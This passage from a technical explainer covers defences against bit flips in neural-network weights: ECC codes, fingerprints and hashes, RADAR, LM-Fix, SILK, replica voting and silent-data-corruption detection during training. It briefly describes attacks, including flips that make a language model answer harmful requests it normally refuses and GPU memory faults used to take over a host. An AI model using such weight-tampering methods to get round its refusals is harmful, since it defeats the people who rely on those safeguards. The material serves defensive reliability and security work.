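The silent corruption came from three flips in one block. As in the Hamming example, the decoder treated them as a single flip, changed a fourth bit and counted a corrected error. The program kept running with the wrong data. If that data had been a weight, the only sign of the corruption would have been one extra error in the count of corrected errors.

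A detected error can still do harm, because the GPU takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and until then they can read the bad data and compute with it. Lin and colleagues used this delay to take over the host computer through a corrupted page table, but only when the computer did not restrict which parts of its memory the GPU could reach. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable places for such an attack. With the silent corruption, the takeover worked despite the memory restriction.

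The design of NVIDIA's code is still unknown, but these experiments also give some clues to it. The GPU sometimes repaired two flips in the same 32 bytes, which a single SECDED code over the whole block could not do. This supports the assumption of two smaller codes. On the other hand, the 94 uncorrectable errors are closer to the 102 pairs that the team had found in 32-byte blocks than to the 53 in 16-byte blocks, although the two campaigns may have differed in other ways. The GPU also changed extra bits after many detected errors, leaving about five wrong bits on average, whereas a textbook SECDED decoder leaves a double error alone.

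Error correction is still well worth having for someone running a model on such a card. An attacker can ruin an unprotected model with one flip in a top exponent bit, but error correction raises the requirement to at least three flips in one block, in a combination that the decoder miscorrects and that damages an important weight. GPUThor reports one silent error in about four days. Repeated crashes and the takeover of the machine are the more realistic dangers.

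The corrected-error counter is only a limited warning of hammering, because it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising.

### Stronger codes for the same 16 bits

Many natural memory errors affect several neighbouring bits, because cells share wiring and circuits. A code can use this by treating a group of bits as one symbol. Reed–Solomon codes, the best-known family of this kind, need two check symbols for every wrong symbol they correct, however many of its bits are wrong. With 8-bit symbols, the GPU's 16 check bits can repair any single byte in a 32-byte block.

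But a check result that the decoder uses for a repair can't also serve as a warning. Ko and colleagues calculate that the byte-correcting code detects about 86.8% of errors too large for it to correct, compared with 99.6% for SECDED. They write that manufacturers often prefer SECDED for this reason and accept more interruptions.

*Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* presents codes, designed from neutron tests, that avoid much of this compromise. Compared with SECDED, they lower the risk of silent corruption by a factor of up to 100,000 and the number of uncorrectable errors by a factor of up to 7.87, with no additional check bits. These gains apply to errors caused by radiation. Rowhammer flips depend on where the weak cells are, so the codes might help less against a Rowhammer attack.

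Servers often use a stronger scheme called chipkill, which spreads each block over several memory chips and can survive the loss of one. Lin and colleagues suggest it as a defence for GPUs. However, a GPU fetches each block from a single memory device, so there are no other chips to reconstruct the data from. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* calls correcting a whole device expensive and impractical on GPUs.

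Adding a second code on top of the first can backfire. Many newer memories correct errors inside the chip before the processor's own code checks the data. If the inner code can correct only one flip, it may add a third when it encounters two. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that this happens to about 45% of double flips, and that an outer SECDED code then miscorrects about 55% of the resulting triples. At those rates, about a quarter of double flips would become silent corruption, although the outer code alone would have detected them all. DDR5 limits the problem with a rule that keeps any wrong correction close to the original error. In *Cerberus*, the memory controller instead calculates one set of check bits that all the layers share. In the team's evaluation, this design was more reliable than current HBM and used a third less storage for check bits.

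### Protecting the size of a number instead of its bits

Neural networks tolerate small errors in their weights, so a code for them doesn't have to restore every bit. RangeGuard, the code that Ko and colleagues propose, protects only the approximate size of each number. When the hardware writes a block, it assigns each value to one of a few ranges and calculates Reed–Solomon check bits from the range labels. It stores the data and the check bits but not the labels. When it reads the block, it recalculates the labels and compares them with the check bits. If a value has moved into another range, the hardware replaces it with a typical value from the correct range.

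One of the paper's example tables has four ranges. The lowest covers magnitudes below 2 and has a typical value of 0.5. Suppose the top exponent bit of a BF16 weight flips, changing the weight from 0.02 to 7 × 10^36. RangeGuard would put the weight back in the lowest range and set it to 0.5, which is 25 times too large but far less harmful than the corrupted value.

Because the labels are so short, 16 check bits are enough for one version to handle damage to two separate 32-bit pieces of a 32-byte block, or up to 64 wrong bits. In simulations with clustered errors, two unprotected Llama models lost accuracy sharply when about one bit in 10 billion was wrong. With RangeGuard, Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to its normal accuracy up to one wrong bit in 10 million, and Llama-3.2-1B up to one in a million. A simulated GPU ran 0.008% slower with RangeGuard than with SECDED.

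The comparison with unprotected models makes the benefit look larger than it would be in a data centre. SECDED would detect most of these large errors and stop the program, so RangeGuard's main advantage over SECDED would be fewer interruptions. RangeGuard also ignores any error that leaves a value in the same range. The simple version checks only the exponent, so it would miss a flipped sign bit, which is enough for some of the single-flip attacks on language models. Replacing SECDED with this version would therefore weaken a system that has to resist flips chosen by an attacker.

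A much simpler method, called weight nulling, uses the lowest bit of each weight as a parity bit, so it needs no separate check bits. If the parity is wrong, it replaces the weight with zero. Losing the lowest bit hardly matters, and zero is a reasonable substitute for most weights because they are small. But a parity bit can't detect an even number of flips in the same weight. In the simulations by Ko and colleagues, weight nulling did little to protect the language models against clustered errors.

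### Errors that memory codes cannot detect

A memory code can detect only changes made after the hardware calculates a block's check bits. If the value was already wrong at that point, the check bits match the wrong value. Suppose an arithmetic unit should output 1011 but outputs 0000. The hardware then stores 00000000, a valid word in the Hamming example, and every later check passes. This is how the defective GPUs at ByteDance could silently corrupt data despite the error correction in their memory.

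Sullivan and colleagues note that GPUs for computing protect their main memory, caches and registers with codes. These codes don't check the GPU's calculations, but running instructions twice can. Ko and colleagues cite SwapCodes, a method that combines duplicate instructions with the registers' error-correcting codes to detect transient faults in the GPU's processing circuits.

The same limit applies to deliberate changes. An attacker who gains write access through a corrupted page table can change a weight with an ordinary write, and the hardware generates correct check bits for the new value. A model file that was damaged before loading also gets valid check bits on every GPU that loads it. If an address fault makes the memory return the wrong block, that block still passes its check unless the code also includes the address.

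## Checking one copy against a stored fingerprint

Software can compute and store a fingerprint of a block of weights while they are correct, then compute it again later. If the two values differ, something has changed. Memory hardware updates its check bits at every write, so they match even when a program writes a wrong value. The stored fingerprint stays the same until someone replaces it, so it also reveals unwanted writes. The method suits inference, where the weights should not change. During training they change at every step, and each new fingerprint would be computed from weights that already contain any error in the latest update.

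### Parity, sums and hashes

The smallest fingerprint is a parity bit, which misses any even number of flips. A sum of the weights holds more information, and any single flip changes it, but two flips can cancel out. For example, the INT8 weights 20 and −30 add up to −10. If the top bit of each flips, they become −108 and 98, which also add up to −10. This is unlikely by accident, because the two flips must hit the same block and change the sum by equal and opposite amounts. But an attacker who knows about the sum can add the second flip on purpose.

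A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the bits of a block as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed value using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder. Each position affects the remainder differently, so the two flips in the example would not cancel. A 13-bit CRC can detect every single or double flip in 512 INT8 weights, and it would miss about one in 8,000 larger random errors. However, an attacker who can choose enough flips can find a combination that leaves the remainder unchanged.

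A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 prevents this. SHA-256 turns any amount of data into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. However, it is slow on large models. *Modelstamp* (2026) reports 3.3 seconds for a 1 GiB file, or about 310 MiB per second. At that speed, a 16 GB language model would take about 50 seconds. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports several minutes for a 100 GB model. Small models take much less time. In *BridgeHammer* (2026), hashing an image classifier took 2.4 milliseconds for 262 KiB of weights and 206 milliseconds for 24.3 MiB.

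SHA-256 is slow on large files partly because each step needs the result of the previous one, so a GPU cannot split the work among its many units. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each block of the file separately, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash is left. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) used this and a similar method to hash models on a GPU up to 269 times as fast as on a CPU. An operator who also stores the intermediate hashes can trace a mismatch at the top of the tree down to the damaged block.

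Any complete check has to read all the weights. Reading 16 GB takes at least 16 milliseconds at 1 TB per second, a typical speed for GPU memory. A language model serving one user reads about as much data to produce a single token.

| Fingerprint | Size | Errors it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 bit per block | Any even number of flips | Very low |
| Sum | One number per block | Changes that cancel | One addition per weight |
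| CRC | 13 bits per 512 INT8 weights | About 1 in 8,000 random errors of three or more flips | 9.7% more computing time in a simulation of ResNet-18 |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits for any amount of data | None in practice | About 3.3 seconds per GiB on a CPU |

### RADAR

In *RADAR* (2021), Li, Rakin and colleagues presented a check that needs little enough computation to run whenever weights move from main memory into the processor's cache. They first examined 100 simulated runs of the gradient-based attack from 2019 on an INT8 version of ResNet-18, with ten flips per run. Of the 1,000 flips, 913 hit the top bit of a weight. Most of these weights were close to zero, so the flip made them much larger. The team therefore concentrated on the top bit.

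The check has five steps:

1. The software divides each layer's weights into groups of, for example, 512. The members of a group come from places far apart in the layer, so flips in neighbouring weights fall into different groups.
2. A secret 16-bit key, different for each layer, determines which weights the software adds and which it subtracts.
3. The software calculates the total M and keeps only two bits of it, ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2. These two bits are the group's signature.
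4. It compares the signature with the one it recorded when the weights were correct.
5. If the signatures differ, it sets every weight in the group to zero.

A flip in a top bit changes M by 128, which always changes the first signature bit. Two such flips in one group either change M by 256, which changes the second bit, or cancel.

Suppose a group contains the weights 20, −30, 5 and 12, and the software uses the key to choose which weights to subtract, here only the second. The total is 20 + 30 + 5 + 12 = 67, so both signature bits are 0. After the two flips from the earlier example, the total is −108 − 98 + 5 + 12 = −189. The first bit is still 0, but the second is now 1, so the check finds an error that an ordinary sum would miss.

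Two flips can still cancel when the software uses a key. If it adds one weight and subtracts another, flips in the same direction cancel, rather than flips in opposite directions. With a random key, about half of all double flips within a group go undetected, but an attacker without the key cannot tell which half. The spacing between group members is also secret, so the attacker does not know which weights share a group.

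On average, the check found 9.6 of the ten flips in ResNet-18. The flips had lowered the network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. Setting the suspect groups to zero raised accuracy to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and to 60.7% with groups of 512. The remaining loss comes partly from flips the check missed and partly from correct weights the repair erased, up to about 5,000 of them with the larger groups. The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy above 69%, which does not match these results.

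With groups of 512, the signatures take up 5.6 KB, compared with 36.4 KB for the CRC. In a simulation, the check made the network 1.8% slower.

The check is weaker for lower bits, but an attacker who avoids the top bit has to flip about 30 bits instead of 10 to do similar damage to the smaller network, ResNet-20. A third signature bit would also protect the second-highest bit of each weight.

### Checks for language models

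*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model by running it instead of reading its weights separately. The method gives the model a fixed text, has it produce one token, and compares the numbers from its last layer with a stored record. A wrong weight usually changes these numbers slightly, even if the model still produces the same token. A longer text makes the test more sensitive because each weight multiplies more activations.

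The team tested ten versions of language models with 1 to 30 billion weights, and simulated 500,000 single flips in each. The table gives the range across the ten versions. The extra time is for a check after every answer, with answers of up to 200 tokens.

| Length of test text | Single flips detected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1–7.7% |
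| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–29% |

The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on the models' perplexity. This is reassuring for accidental flips, but *BitFlipScope* notes that a fixed text may leave some parts of the network unused, and that an attacker could exploit this. Mixture-of-experts models seem especially exposed, because a short text may not activate every expert. The test also requires the model to produce exactly the same numbers each time, which may be difficult on a server that processes requests in varying groups.

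*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a circuit that checks the weights each time the processor reads them from memory. Most of the check values need no extra storage because they are in the lowest bits of the weights themselves. A 256-byte unit holds 512 INT4 weights, and therefore 512 lowest bits. Before deployment, software changes some of these bits so that they satisfy 36 equations, which depend on a secret key and the other data. Many combinations satisfy the equations, so the software can choose one that does little harm. It can also adjust later weights to compensate. This method raised the perplexity of TinyLlama, a small language model, by 0.07%, compared with 29.5% for always using the same bit positions.

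The processor starts to compute with a unit only after the next one has also passed the check. It keeps the results on the chip until a longer check over 32 units succeeds. If a check fails, the processor discards the results but cannot repair the weights. In simulation, these checks slowed the reading of Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights by 0.41%. The circuit and its buffers would take up about a quarter of the small AI processor the team used as a test case.

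Cached data is easier to repair because the model can calculate it again. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, added SHA-256 checks to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The checks cover the intermediate results that vLLM stores for instructions shared by many requests. Whenever vLLM reuses a block of these results, it checks the block's hash and recalculates the block if the hash has changed. The checks found all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms.

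The checks caused no measurable slowdown, but the test computer handled one request at a time and its CPU and GPU shared the same memory. On most servers, each check would have to copy about 2.25 MiB from the GPU to the CPU. vLLM's maintainers declined the change because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

### A check at loading: INTELLECT-2

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 32 billion weights using computers contributed from around the world. These computers, called workers, generated answers with the latest weights. Central training machines used the answers to update the weights, then sent out a checkpoint, a saved copy of the updated model.

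Each worker downloads the checkpoint in pieces from relay servers, assembles them, and compares the SHA-256 hash of the result with the hash from the training machines. If the hashes differ, the worker discards the checkpoint and tries the next one, because the weights would probably be out of date by the time it had downloaded them again. The workers' owners have an incentive to check because the project can penalise them for answers from wrong weights.

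This check finds damage from downloading or assembling the file. It cannot find errors that were already in the weights when the training machines computed the hash, or flips that happen after the worker loads the weights into GPU memory.

The project checks the computation separately. Workers submit a compact record of the model's internal values with each answer, and a trusted computer recalculates those values and compares them with the record. This check is meant to catch workers that use a different model, but it might also reveal a later bit flip if the effect is large enough.

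Gan and Ghodsi likewise check models as they enter GPU memory but do not cover later changes. According to Spoczynski and Melara, current systems typically do little or no monitoring after the first check.

### The time between check and use

Suppose software checks the weights every T seconds and a persistent fault occurs at a random moment. The next check comes between 0 and T seconds later, so the fault goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average. If the model answers r requests per second, it produces about rT/2 answers with the damaged weights in that time. An example command in Spoczynski and Melara's paper repeats the check every 30 seconds. At ten requests per second, a fault would affect 150 answers on average and at most about 300.

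More frequent checks reduce this number but use more processor time. A check that takes c seconds occupies the processor for a fraction c/T of the time. One CPU that needs 50 seconds to hash a 16 GB model cannot do so every 30 seconds. Hashing the model once an hour would take 1.4% of the CPU's time, but a fault would then last half an hour on average.

An attacker who knows the schedule can cause the fault just after a check and have almost the full T seconds before the next one. An attacker who also knows where the weak cells are can flip one within a fraction of a second. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that long intervals are still safe because Rowhammer is slow, but the 30 hours per memory bank that they cite from GPUHammer was the time needed to search for weak cells.

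If the software checks the weights before using them, a bit can flip in between. For persistent faults, it is better to generate the answer and then check the model before delivering the answer, as Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend. Any persistent fault that affected the answer is still there during the check, unless something has overwritten it.

No later check of the stored weights can find a transient fault. The checks in *SILK* come closer because they examine the data as it reaches the processor, but they do not cover errors in later calculations.

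### Where to keep the fingerprints

A fingerprint helps against an attacker only if the attacker cannot replace it. Anyone can compute the SHA-256 hash of altered weights, so an attacker who can overwrite both the weights and the stored hash can make them match. An accidental flip in the stored hash only causes a false alarm.

Li and colleagues keep their signatures in on-chip memory and assume that the attacker cannot change it. This is realistic for 5.6 KB of signatures, but a language model with eight billion weights would need about 4 MB, a considerable share of the memory on many chips.

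A secret key reduces the amount of data that needs protection. In *SILK*, the check values are in ordinary memory along with the weights, but computing valid ones requires the key, which is on the chip. Digital signatures serve a similar purpose for model files. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and users can verify the signature with the public key but cannot use it to create a new signature. In INTELLECT-2, the workers receive the reference hash through the same relay servers as the weights, so those servers have to be trustworthy.

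The program that makes the comparison needs protection too, because an attacker who has taken over the computer through a corrupted page table can switch off the check or make it always report success. Spoczynski and Melara also warn about reusing the saved result of a slow check, because the weights may have changed since.

### Repair without a second copy in memory

The simplest repair is to reload the weights from disk. This restores them exactly if the file is intact, which a hash can confirm. Large models take a long time to load, especially over a network, but if each layer has its own fingerprint, the software can reload only the damaged layer. A flip may return if the weight is in a weak memory cell, so Tahmasivand and colleagues' system alerts staff when faults persist.

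Setting weights to zero is faster and needs no correct copy. The method in *BitFlipScope* can do this even without stored fingerprints. It slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution to the network and measures the model's error on test questions with known answers. If the error falls when a block is weakened and rises when it is strengthened, the block is probably damaged, and the software switches it off. In one test, a flip lowered the MMLU accuracy of a Llama model with three billion weights from 61% to 3.2%, and this repair raised it to 51%. For a model with eight billion weights, accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%.

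Clipping replaces any weight outside the layer's normal range with the nearest value inside it. A weight that jumps to 7 × 10^36 is reduced to the layer's largest normal value, which is still wrong but much less harmful. Clipping has no effect on flips that keep a weight within the range. *BitHydra* (2025), which describes an attack that makes language models give very long answers, found that clipping offered only partial protection.

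Software can also calculate lost weights from a layer's known inputs and outputs. Suppose a layer has two weights. According to a stored record, the inputs 1 and 2 gave the output 0.08, and the inputs 3 and 1 gave 0.09:

w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.08

3w₁ + w₂ = 0.09

The only solution is w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.03, whatever values are now in memory. Each lost weight requires one independent equation, and each equation requires one stored output.

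Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020), in *MILR*, used this method on small image classifiers. They replaced whole layers of a digit-recognition network with random numbers and restored full accuracy for most of them, but two layers had too few equations. The stored records took 6.81 MB, slightly more than the 6.68 MB of a complete backup. A backup with a hash would have been simpler and would have avoided the rounding errors from solving the equations.

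The method saves space only if few weights are wrong. Tahmasivand and colleagues store enough equations to recover up to 50 weights per layer, which takes 1.9 to 5% of the model's memory. They treat the bits of each weight as a whole number, so the repair is exact. Repair was over 100 times faster than reloading the model. But an electromagnetic pulse that changes millions of bits would far exceed that limit of 50 weights per layer.

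The value of each repair depends on whether the flip has caused a collapse, a subtle loss of accuracy or a hidden change.

| Repair | Collapse | Subtle loss | Hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reloading from disk | Exact | Exact if a check finds the flip | Exact if a check finds the flip |
| Solving for lost weights | Exact if few weights are wrong | Exact if a check finds the flip | Exact if a check finds the flip |
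| Zeroing a small group | Restores most of the accuracy | May do more harm than the flip | Removes the altered weight, with some loss of accuracy |
| Switching off a block | Restores much of the accuracy | Probably does more harm than the flip | Unlikely to find the right block |
| Clipping | Helps if the weight is far outside its range | Usually no effect | Usually no effect |

A hash detects altered bits regardless of how the model behaves, so it also reveals changes that test questions would miss. Tahmasivand and colleagues also detected such changes by comparing exact output values. They simulated two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to make a language model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The comparison detected the flips in every variant, and the repair restored the original weights.

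## Comparing replicas and repairing by majority

Stored fingerprints help little during training, because every update changes the weights. But large training runs and busy services already keep several replicas of a model, and software can compare them.

### Two copies, three copies and more

If two copies of a weight differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three copies, software can take the value that two of them share. In general, a majority vote over 2f + 1 copies gives the correct value even if f of them are wrong, because the other f + 1 form a majority.

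The mathematician John von Neumann began the study of reliable computing with unreliable parts in 1956, as Dutta, Bai and colleagues recount in *CodeNet* (2019). One of his designs ran three copies of a circuit and passed their outputs to a part that selected the majority value. Engineers now call this design triple modular redundancy.

Suppose each copy of a bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of three is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

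P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each copy of a bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a vote among three copies is wrong with probability about 3p² when p is small. A 1% chance of error per copy therefore falls to 0.03%. With five copies, the vote is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 10p³. Voting helps less when p is large. An electromagnetic pulse changed about 6% of the bits in the memory chip that Breier and colleagues tested. If three copies each had 6% of their bits flipped at random, the vote would still get about 1% of the bits wrong, far too many for most networks. If the pulse hit only one copy, the vote would restore every bit.

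If the voter itself gives the wrong result with a small probability v, the total chance of error is about v + 3p², so the outcome is never more reliable than the voter. The formula assumes that the copies flip independently. If one event flips the same bit in two of the three copies, the vote overwrites the correct value in the third copy with the wrong one.

### An example with 70 billion weights

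A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights has 1.12 × 10^12 bits and takes up 140 GB. Suppose each bit flips with probability 10^−12 between one check and the next. Each copy then has about 1.1 flips on average. The expected number of bits for which the majority of three is wrong is

1.12 × 10^12 × 3 × (10^−12)² ≈ 3 × 10^−12

With one check per hour, a wrong majority would occur about once in 34 million years. Less frequent checks give flips more time to accumulate, so doubling the interval doubles p. This makes a wrong majority four times as likely at each check and twice as likely per year.

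This result requires a vote on every bit, and exchanging 140 GB per copy at each check would be slow. Exchanging one hash of the whole model would be fast, but in this example the hashes would usually give no majority. A given copy has no flips in only 33% of intervals, so in about three quarters of intervals at least two of the three copies are damaged. The damage is almost certainly in different places, so all three hashes differ.

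### Finding the damaged block

Hashing the weights in blocks avoids both problems. With blocks of 1 MB, each replica has 140,000 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the size of a SHA-256 hash, these take up about 4.5 MB. The check then works as follows:

1. All replicas stop changing their weights at the same point, for example after the same training step.
2. Each replica hashes its blocks in the same order and sends the list of hashes to the others.
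3. The software compares the hashes of each block across the three replicas.
4. If one hash differs from the other two, the software copies that block from one of the two replicas that agree, then hashes it again to confirm the repair.
5. If all three hashes differ, the software fetches all three versions of the block and votes bit by bit.
6. It records the location of the damage, so that staff notice if the same memory fails repeatedly.

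The correct data can still be recoverable when all three copies of a block have different hashes. A hash doesn't show which bits changed, so two copies with flips in different places count as two wrong blocks, even though every bit still has a correct majority. The table shows this for one INT8 weight whose correct value is 20, with a different bit flipped in each copy.

| Copy | Stored bits | Value |
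|---|---|---|
| A | 10010100 | −108 |
| B | 00010101 | 21 |
| C | 00010000 | 16 |
| Majority of each bit | 00010100 | 20 |

No copy is right, and comparing whole values or hashes would find no two that agree. The bit-by-bit vote still recovers 20.

Smaller blocks make this case rarer, but they need more hashes. The next table gives the figures for the 70-billion-weight model with the same flip probability.

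| Block size | Hashes per replica | Size of all hashes | Checks in which some block has three different hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1 | 32 bytes | 3 in 4 |
| 100 MB | 1,400 | 45 KB | 1 in 370 |
| 1 MB | 140,000 | 4.5 MB | 1 in 37,000 |
| 10 KB | 14 million | 450 MB | 1 in 3.7 million |

With 1 MB blocks and hourly checks, the software would need the bit-by-bit vote about once every four years, and each vote would require transferring only 3 MB.

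The vote is unnecessary if the operator has a trusted hash of each block. A copy of a block that matches the hash is correct even if all the other copies differ, so two replicas are enough for detection and repair as long as each block is intact in at least one of them. Voting therefore matters less for a finished model, whose weights no longer change, than for a model in training.

### Hash checks during training

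The replicas in data-parallel training start with the same weights and apply the same updates, so their weights should stay identical to the last bit. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, describes a check for this. At regular intervals during training, Poolside's software hashes the weights of every replica and confirms that the hashes match. The larger of the report's two models has 226 billion weights and was trained on 6,144 GPUs.

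The main purpose of the comparison is to catch defective GPUs that calculate wrongly. In one run, Poolside found a machine that silently produced wrong results. The sign was an abnormal gradient norm (the overall size of the training signal), with peaks of about one million. The machine had shown only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, which Poolside attributes to their smaller activations. After engineers isolated it, training continued and soon recovered.

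The hashes also exposed software errors. In one case, the program that saves checkpoints had converted some settings of the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, to 64-bit numbers on one replica, while the other replicas used 32-bit numbers. That replica's weights slowly drifted away from the others'. Copying the majority's weights over the odd replica would have corrected the weights but left the bug in place, so engineers need to find the cause of a mismatch as well as repair it.

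Healthy replicas match exactly only if they do all their arithmetic in the same order, because floating-point addition rounds after each step. In FP32, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums among many units, and the order can change from run to run. Poolside found several such differences in its optimiser through its checks, and fixed them by forcing deterministic algorithms for the affected calculations.

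This need not reduce speed much. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01% in the time per step at ByteDance, and a 70% reduction in debugging time. They also had to keep the order in which machines combine their results over the network constant, because the communication software otherwise changes it when a connection fails or slows down.

### Replaying the same data on two replicas

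Replicas normally process different data, so their intermediate results differ even when the hardware is healthy. SDCHunter, ByteDance's diagnosis system, makes these results comparable by giving replicas the same data. After an anomaly such as a sudden rise in the training error, it divides the machines into two replicas and repeats the recent steps from a checkpoint on both. It hashes the values that pass between successive groups of layers. If the hashes differ, it can add a third replica on spare machines to determine which of the first two is wrong.

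Comparing hashes at these boundaries slowed training by less than 4% in tests with 128 and 512 GPUs, while hashing every intermediate result made training several times slower. The replay usually takes fewer than 100 steps. The job then restarts from a checkpoint without the suspect machines, and a more detailed comparison identifies the defective GPU while training continues on other machines.

By the time of publication, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs. Standard diagnostic and stress tests detected only 20 to 30% of them, and a method that searches for inputs likely to expose silent corruption detected 37.5%. The defects often appear only with certain calculations and input values, which a replay of the real workload reproduces. The paper reports that SDCHunter detected 100% of confirmed defective GPUs, but these appear to be the same 40 it had found, so its 91% detection rate for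 simulated faults is more informative.

This method uses voting in production, with a third replica to break ties, but the vote identifies faulty hardware instead of repairing weights. It also runs only after an anomaly is detected. Zheng and colleagues would like to run it continuously, but the overhead of hashing is still the main obstacle.

### Errors that spread before the comparison

Comparing weights cannot detect an error that reaches every replica through the averaged gradient. Each replica calculates a gradient from its own data, and the training software averages these gradients. If one replica's gradient is wrong, the average is wrong too, and all replicas apply the same wrong update, so the hashes of their weights still match. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* raises this objection to a 2023 recommendation by Elsen and colleagues to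 compare checksums of the weights and the optimiser's stored values. Comparing hashes does catch errors that arise after the averaging, when each replica applies the update separately.

The training loss, which operators usually watch, is a poor substitute for comparing replicas. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. In the worst case, the errors changed the gradient by 5.1% of its size. The loss was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy machines, even as the weights drifted apart.

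The drift was usually harmless. Models that the team later fine-tuned on faulty machines mostly scored about as well as those from the healthy machine. But in one case the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model answered none of the test questions correctly.

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose an extra "shadow" replica. At each step it would process the same data as one of the ordinary replicas, and the two gradients would be compared before averaging. A run with 64 replicas would need a 65th, or about 1.6% more hardware. If the shadow replica checked the others in turn, it would take at most 64 steps to find a machine that errs at every step. But it would have only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a single error in a random replica. A difference between the two gradients also doesn't show which is wrong, so the software would have to repeat the calculation on a third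 machine.

Ma and colleagues did not build the shadow replica. They compare it to Google's practice, when training its Gemini models, of scanning for silent corruption with spare machines and replaying calculations to isolate the source.

### Checking the arithmetic with sums

A cheaper alternative is to check the matrix multiplications, which make up most of a network's arithmetic. If C = AB, then the sums of the rows of C must equal A multiplied by the sums of the rows of B. For example:

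A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = AB = (19 22; 43 50)

Here a semicolon separates the rows. The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault changes the 22 to 26, the first row of C adds up to 45 instead of 41, and the check fails. For large matrices, the check takes far less computation than a second multiplication.

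Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check has to tolerate small differences. When Ma and colleagues added it to training in FP32, it often reported errors on one faulty machine but found few or none on the others. They suggest that the errors it missed may have been smaller than the tolerance or occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The check also reduced the load on the processor, which they think may have made the defects appear less often. In BF16, which rounds much more coarsely, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines.

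Lei and colleagues solved much of the rounding problem in AEGIS, a detection system at ByteDance. GPUs typically add up the products of BF16 numbers in FP32 and round only the final result to BF16. AEGIS computes its sums from the FP32 values before that rounding. In tests, this version found nearly all simulated errors about as large as the usual rounding difference. A version that used the rounded results needed errors roughly 10,000 times as large to do as well. When AEGIS finds a suspicious difference, it repeats the calculation before reporting a fault, which prevents false alarms from rounding. The failure in 2025 was therefore partly due to the implementation and doesn't rule out the method.

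### Repeating a calculation

Software can also run the same calculation twice on the same hardware, which provides redundancy in time instead of in space. Many training programs already do this because they save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them to compute the gradient. AEGIS keeps a small fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second.

This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected at ByteDance. The matrix sums and related warnings found the other six, although AEGIS ran those checks on only a sample of the calculations. Only three of the 18 incidents had caused a visible failure. AEGIS identified 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%.

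One of the faults that the repeated calculations exposed was a bit flip in GPU memory. A saved FP32 value had one different bit when the software read it back, and the memory's error correction did not report the flip. Lei and colleagues suspect that this protection had failed, so even well-protected GPU memory can occasionally corrupt data silently.

Two studies from 2026 repeat calculations both to detect faults and to repair training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* monitors the size of the weight updates and repeats the latest step if that size changes abruptly. The study used one GPU and models with up to 1.3 billion weights, and simulated a fault about every 100 steps. The faults raised the final loss of the smallest model from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating steps brought it back to 3.50. Without this repair, each fault set training back about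 30 to 40 steps.

The paper reports roughly 1% extra time. But Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, measured 11 to 12% when they ran the same method on their own system, so the lower figure may not apply elsewhere.

Xia and colleagues simulated faults in different parts of a transformer and found that errors in the queries and keys, the vectors from which the model calculates attention scores, did the most lasting damage, although they changed the loss only slightly at first. TrainSDC therefore calculates the queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results. For other parts of the network, it measures how much each replica's values grow from layer to layer and compares that growth with the median of the other replicas. This rough vote works even though the replicas process different data. If either check fails, the software discards the training step and repeats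 it.

TrainSDC slowed the training of a Llama model with one billion weights by 1.65% and of a smaller Qwen model by 6.76%. With heavy simulated faults, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended close to the fault-free result. Recomputation accounts for only part of this improvement. With lighter faults, checking the queries and keys alone left more than 90% of the loss that the faults added. Most of the improvement came from a third measure, which temporarily multiplies the gradients by 2^15. This sets more of their exponent bits to 1, so more possible flips shrink a gradient instead of enlarging it.

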